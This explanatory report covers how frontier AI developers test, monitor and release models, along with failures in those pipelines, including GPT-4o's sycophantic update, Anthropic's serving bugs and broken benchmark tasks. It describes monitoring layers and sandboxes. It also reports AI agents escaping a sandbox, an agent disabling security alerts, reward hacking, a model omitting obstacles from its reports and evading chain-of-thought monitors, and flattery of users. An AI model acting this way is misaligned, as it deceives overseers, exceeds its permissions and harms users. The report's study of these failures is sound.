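# Breakdowns in evaluation and release pipelines at frontier AI developers

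## How do frontier developers test, monitor and approve a model?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before offering a new model to the public, the company checks the training, tests the model's capabilities and behavior, builds safeguards and decides whether to release it. After the release, it monitors how people use the model. These steps make up the model's pipeline. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

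A breakdown is a failure of a step in the pipeline, such as a filter for dangerous answers being off for a week. The term excludes faults in the model that these steps exist to catch, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. A developer that investigates a breakdown may publish a postmortem, a written account of the failure, its causes and the corrections.

### What a safety framework contains

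Frontier developers set the rules for their pipelines in safety frameworks, published policies that tie dangerous abilities to safeguards and release decisions. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025.

The main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks use these thresholds, most often for cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did.

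All twelve companies describe some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and some procedure for updating the policy. Fewer make more demanding commitments. By METR's count, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to tests that draw out a model's full ability. Cohere's framework has neither kind of halting condition. An outsider therefore can't infer much about what would make a company halt development or deployment just from knowing that it has a safety framework.

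California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. It also governs incident reporting. OpenAI addresses that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

### Training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a convenient example to follow through these stages.

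In the research stage, a developer improves a model largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task and its automatic score together form a training environment. For example, the task might be to fix a faulty program, scored by the share of a set of tests that pass. Researchers have to check that the score rewards what the designer intended. A model that deletes the failing tests gets full marks without fixing the program. Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

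According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, researchers also track flags for misbehaviour throughout a training run and use them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. The flags come from monitors, which are automated or human checks on what a model is doing, during a run or afterwards. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes several layers of monitoring: probes that detect patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewers that assess its conversations and tool use, and investigative agents that go through whole transcripts and system records. Serious alerts go to a person. In September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a human responder began investigating three minutes later.

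Much of this depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI points out that a model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out, so the company tests how readable its models' reasoning is.

Throughout this stage, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. OpenAI relies on sandboxes most heavily here because this is when it knows least about how the model will behave. It tightened them after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a central stop control that can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of the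 order.

Formal requirements at this stage are recent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI calls this kind of safety case an "aspirational north star".

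### Evaluations

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The two kinds lead to different decisions.

Developers use capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI (2025), its preparedness team identifies and measures these abilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. If the results are unclear, OpenAI may follow up with a "deep dive", such as attempts by experts to draw out the ability or laboratory studies with human participants. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure, and they run it on its highest settings with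 the best available tools. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

Behaviour evaluations measure what a model does with its abilities. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 gets around explicit restrictions, conceals obstacles from users, exceeds its permissions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. A fixed set of such tests mostly catches faults that somebody has already thought of. A model can pass its tests and still be released with a serious fault, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was.

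A second difficulty is that models often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that reason a good deal about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are of some use for ranking models, but they are a poor guide to how often a given model will misbehave.

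A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that builds tests or runs them on a developer's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to such things as unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI commits to less in its Preparedness Framework, which provides for outside testing where the company judges that a deployment warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible".

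### Safeguards

Once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff start work on the safeguards it requires. Besides training the model to refuse, the most common safeguard against misuse is a classifier, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs and can block the prohibited ones. For example, it might read a request for how to make a toxin and stop the answer before the user sees it.

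A classifier's value depends on both how accurately it distinguishes dangerous content from harmless content, such as toxins from cooking, and its coverage. Coverage is the share of model activity on which a safeguard or monitor runs. Even an excellent classifier with 90 per cent coverage leaves a tenth of conversations unprotected.

Under OpenAI's framework, this step produces a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk. They assess harm by malicious users separately from harm the model does of its own accord. They may argue that malicious users are contained because the model refuses reliably, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. They may argue that the model itself is contained because it lacks the ability to do the harm,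 follows instructions consistently, would be caught by oversight, or has no way to act.

### Internal use before release

Employees use a new model for real work before customers get it, and the safeguards planned for customers may not be in place yet. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misuse of a model rated High in biology "before external deployment", so internal use relies on the company's security controls. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, but only when internal use is large in scale. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, regardless of release plans. Evaluation creates a further risk because it requires a copy of the model that hardly ever refuses requests.

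An internal model can also have access to more systems than a public one. According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees may give a model access to resources including the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed one case in which an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts too.

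OpenAI therefore relies heavily on monitoring. The Tribune reported that by the end of October 2026, the company's monitors covered all internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. By then they also covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for weaker models that were still more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI uses the monitors' findings to help decide whether employees may keep using a model and whether it is fit for external release.

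### The release decision

Both reports go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It then judges the safeguards and can recommend deployment, request more evidence or find the protection insufficient. The company's leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

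Only some findings can block a launch under these rules. The 2025 version has three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High finding in one of them bars deployment until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. After a Critical finding, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The company studies five "Research Categories" as well, including the ability to replicate autonomously and the tendency to underperform on purpose in tests, but these have no thresholds. They mostly affect a release by raising the standard of proof for a model that is already High in a Tracked Category. The framework no longer includes persuasion. A high test score doesn't block a release by itself, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

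OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories, according to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Crossing these thresholds made the release more demanding but did not prevent it. The card also reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work, and that it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. No capability threshold covers either result, and neither stopped the launch.

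But leadership can still stop a release over a finding outside the thresholds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back the preceding version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization". The framework might have caught this through the safeguards, where one possible argument is that the model consistently obeys instructions, but it sets no score at which a model fails. Outsiders can check decisions based on the thresholds against a written rule. The rest is left to discretion, which can be stricter or laxer than the rule. The rule is also changing. By August 2026, the company was already preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

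Developers publicly report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, usually at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal deployment, each tracked category and the safeguards.

### Rollout and monitoring afterwards

Developers release some models to a small group first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend access to all approved customers in the same programme over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A limited rollout reduces the number of people who could misuse a model and gives the developer evidence from real use before it decides whether to widen access.

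After release, OpenAI's platform safety teams take over. OpenAI said in 2025 that these teams write the usage policies, monitor users and the model, act against violations and pass what they learn to the teams responsible for earlier stages. Their findings can lead the company to close an account or reconsider whether a safeguard is sufficient. Some findings also become public. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

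### Six ways a step can break

Any of these steps can fail, and the failures fall into six kinds:

1. The step tests the wrong thing, so that a correct result has little bearing on the risk in question.
2. It measures wrongly, because of an error in the task, the scoring or the set-up.
3. It is not running, on some or all of the activity that people believe it covers.
4. Its warning is overruled: the step works, somebody sees the result, and the work continues.
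5. It causes harm itself, for instance when a test damages systems outside the company.
6. It is skipped, although the developer's own rules call for it.

Most breakdowns of these kinds hurt nobody, but they still matter because later decisions rely on the earlier result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of risk management. An organisation gathers information about a risk, uses it to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and then reduces the risk until it is acceptable. An error in the first stage therefore carries over into the other two.

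Under OpenAI's framework, a scoring error that puts a model just below the High threshold in biology can affect later safety decisions even if nobody tries to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, and the model would then be released without the safeguards that a High finding would have required. Smaller models derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures either, because their parent did not cross the threshold. The framework also expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so OpenAI may rely on a mistaken estimate of how well a classifier works for several releases in a row. OpenAI sets the coverage of its monitors partly by how capable it believes a model to be, so a model it underrates may also get less monitoring, which makes the original mistake harder to find.

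## How can a model pass its tests and still be released with a serious fault?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests, but it made the model sycophantic, or prone to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

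### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. For each update to GPT-4o, staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior.

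The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

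OpenAI then ran several checks on the combined model. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, measured maths, coding and personality, among other things. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they looked mostly for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks".

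The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

The staff who talked to the model were less happy with it, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI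 had a specific diagnosis to weigh against its numbers, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling that the model was slightly off.

None of the tests in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, so they could not have detected it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

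The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because the new reward signal had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and the test counted thumbs-up ratings as a success. If users reward flattery, that bias raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. A good result therefore showed that users liked the model, without showing whether they liked it for good reasons.

The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model's improved personality at launch but admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Users complained right away, and by Sunday 27 April the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says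 that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no figure for how many of them used the faulty version.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included GG. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt, but GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

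### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised six changes to its process in May 2025. It has carried out some of them, and others are hard to check from outside.

1. It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even without a precise measurement. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this promise. Its release of GPT-6.2 Astra, despite the finding about omitted obstacles, fits it less well.
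2. It would in some cases add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users could opt in to test a model before launch. The nearest thing to this is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A partner programme isn't necessarily open to any user who wants to join.
3. It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in the final decision. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because the weighing happens inside the company.
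4. It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. The new sycophancy tests are the clearest example of a promise kept.
5. It would better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a set of tests for emotional reliance, which it had described in August as still hard to measure.
6. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It has done the first part more consistently than the second.

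OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, where a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of real answers was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the fall in real use is more convincing than the score on the fixed set. But if the same grader produced both results, neither would include any kind of flattery that the grader overlooks.

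OpenAI also tested for sycophancy when it made a small update to GPT-5 to make it "warmer and friendlier". In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed no rise.

OpenAI communicates changes to its models in its *Model Release Notes*, which now list minor changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser-style phrases. Two entries from June 2025 describe limitations, but the entries for small updates in 2026 mostly describe improvements. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at the "Extended" setting. It disclosed this when it restored the setting on 4 February.

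### Anthropic's server bugs in 2025

A model can also get worse after release without anyone retraining it. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse for some users, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that someone who reached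 the wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so the low average concealed a much worse experience for a minority of users.

On 25 August, a faulty server setting introduced the second bug, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The third bug appeared when new code for choosing the next word of an answer exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a chip. The fault could make the system discard the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the third bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. The company did not publish the share of requests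 affected by either bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the root causes.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad step may not lower the final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. And because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

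Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It also adopted a more exact but slightly less efficient method of choosing words, and added a test for unexpected characters. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

### The Claude Code changes in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another run of complaints to three changes in the product built around its models.

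On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had been slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed with the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision.

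A second change, on 26 March, was supposed to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

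On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Staff later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing instructions one at a time to isolate their effects. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop with the limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

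Anthropic did not say what share of users each of the three changes affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected a different portion of traffic, and that people reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the product.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. In both postmortems, the company wrote that it had trouble telling early complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Its 2025 fixes focused on the servers, and better server tests may do little to catch a fault in how the product handles an idle session.

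### Why the checks missed these faults

| Fault | Time until correction began | Published reach | How it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 4 days | Full rollout, no user count | No sycophancy test, and metrics outweighed testers' doubts |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Noisy evaluations |
| Stray characters | 8 days | None | No test for unexpected characters |
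| Compiler fault | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | None | Appeared only in some configurations |
| Lower default reasoning | 34 days | None | Anthropic accepted a small measured loss |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | None | Tests didn't reproduce idle sessions properly |
| Word limits | 4 days | None | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

Some of these faults (GPT-4o's sycophancy, the stray characters and the word limits) got through because nobody ran the right test in time. For the word limits, a test that could detect the problem existed or was easy to add, but Anthropic used it too late. A developer can fix this kind of gap by adding a test.

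Other tests checked for roughly the right thing under the wrong conditions. The fault deleted reasoning only after an hour's break, and many of Anthropic's staff weren't using the exact version that customers had, so more tests of the same sort wouldn't have helped much.

Tests that don't resemble real use can mislead developers about how a model will behave after release. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in the new answers with the rate after release. They also examined OpenAI's usual test for prohibited content, which uses difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. The real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5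 in 13 cases. The usual test predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of them, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations predicted it correctly in 12.

Even so, the new method might not have caught a fault like GPT-4o's. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that emotional reliance would appear in 10.6 of every 100,000 turns, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times more common than predicted. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to reduce.

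The third problem is that a developer can let metrics override a human warning, and better tests alone won't solve it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, criticised OpenAI for letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks, and considered this the biggest mistake in the GPT-4o case. I think he is right about this case, because the testers were examining something that the metrics didn't cover. That doesn't mean testers should always overrule the metrics. Their judgement is subjective, and OpenAI's postmortem doesn't report how often they had disliked earlier updates that turned out to be fine. A sensible rule would be not to dismiss a tester's warning because of a good score on a metric that couldn't have detected the fault.

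Anthropic's lower reasoning setting differs from all of these cases because the tests showed the loss of intelligence. The company judged that shorter waits were worth it, but many users disagreed.

### Rare faults and noisy scores

A well-designed test can also be too small to reveal a fault. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, a test of *n* independent conversations will contain no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the fault appears in 1 conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 conversations will miss it with probability 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent.

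If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 conversations, or about 300,000 if the fault occurs once in 100,000. Rare faults still matter in a widely used service, because ten million conversations a day would produce the 1-in-1,000 fault about 10,000 times daily. A shorter testing period makes faults more likely to be missed if it leaves time for fewer conversations.

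This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the scoring is correct (flawed benchmarks can make it wrong), and that one example is enough for somebody to notice the fault. Williams and colleagues assumed instead that their audit would reliably spot a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, they could then expect to find faults that occur in roughly 3 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company still relies on targeted tests for rarer and more severe dangers.

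The release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because they didn't score it. Sample size doesn't explain the failure, since the flattery was common enough for users to notice almost at once, and 500 conversations would have contained plenty of it.

Anthropic's routing error could affect requests in a test without noticeably changing the average score. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, a test of 500 live requests has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the model normally succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and misrouting halves that rate, the average score would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score of a 500-task test by about 1.8 points. Staff would have to compare results by server or look for the specific symptom to detect the fault.

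### Is it reasonable to release first and correct quickly?

OpenAI argues that its evaluations can't catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. This is true up to a point, since millions of users will come across rare faults much sooner than a team of testers. But developers don't always have to wait for complaints. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

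Holding back a model can also do harm, because people continue to use the old one, which may be worse. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so another month of testing would have kept GPT-4o as the default for another month. If a company blocked every update that made a tester uneasy, it would also delay many improvements.

The argument against this approach is that developers can correct a fault quickly only if they detect it quickly. HH lasted only a few days because its flattery was absurd. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Milder flattery is harder to catch because people enjoy it and have little reason to complain. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that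 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress at the time.

There are nearly 50 reported cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases show why a rollback can't undo some harms, although they don't establish that sycophancy caused each crisis. HH was also available too briefly for them to show its effects. A rollback also needs a good version to return to, which OpenAI didn't have. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

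Commercial pressure makes it harder to rely on a company's willingness to correct itself. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The accompanying memo included a goal to increase daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In April, HH had scored better on a measure of how often people come back.

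I find the case for quick correction persuasive when a fault is easy to see, does little lasting harm, and there is a safe earlier version to restore. The word limits in Claude Code nearly met those conditions, but sycophancy in a product that people use for personal advice did not. OpenAI had already tried the April update on a small group of users, who liked it, so a slower rollout would help only if someone measured the right thing during it.

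## What happens when the test scores themselves are wrong?

A test can cover the right ability under realistic conditions and still produce a wrong score. Some tasks are broken, so a correct answer fails or a bad one passes. In other cases, the scoring program or the statistics contain a mistake. A model can also cheat, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers reported examples of each in 2026, many of them in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that the industry uses to compare models.

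### Broken tasks in coding tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each task comes from a problem report that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The model's fix has to pass all of them.

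The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to weed out such tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. Staff selected 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised.

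The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular detail of the solution. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a fix for three faults.

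OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's chain of thought included information from the software's release notes, which mention a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce from the benchmark. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they must have seen these in training. This exposure, called contamination, raises scores,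 while overly strict tests lower them, and a single percentage doesn't show the size of either effect.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 judged broken. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. That could be too low, because neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

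The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks rejected every correct answer, no model could have scored above 70 per cent, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. The problem the engineers reported most often was lax tests that let incomplete fixes through. They found this in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents' review found it in only 4.1 per cent. A model might also guess or remember what an overly strict test requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

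Benchmarks outside coding also have flaws on this scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Duke University, Together AI and Stanford, describes an AI agent that checked 168 benchmarks and found critical faults in over 25.7 per cent of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent and changed the models' rankings. An AI auditor can raise false alarms, so confirmed cases are stronger evidence. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses 12 defects that ScienceAgentBench's creators have acknowledged in their 102-task benchmark. Some made a task impossible, and others caused the scoring program to reject correct solutions.

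### Errors in a mathematics test

Expert review doesn't reliably prevent errors in test problems. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Mathematicians write the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and other mathematicians check them. Epoch AI once had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

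In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a new, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results published on 12 June showed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

That is more than eight times the rate in the earlier sample. A random sample should give a fair estimate if the reviewers can spot the errors, so the most likely explanation is that the second group of mathematicians missed much of what the first had missed. OpenAI says of its coding audits that models can now examine prompts, tests and failed attempts in a depth that used to be too expensive, which makes flaws easier to find than they were even recently. If so, benchmarks that nobody has rechecked with these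 tools may be no more reliable than FrontierMath was.

### How broken tasks can keep a model under a threshold

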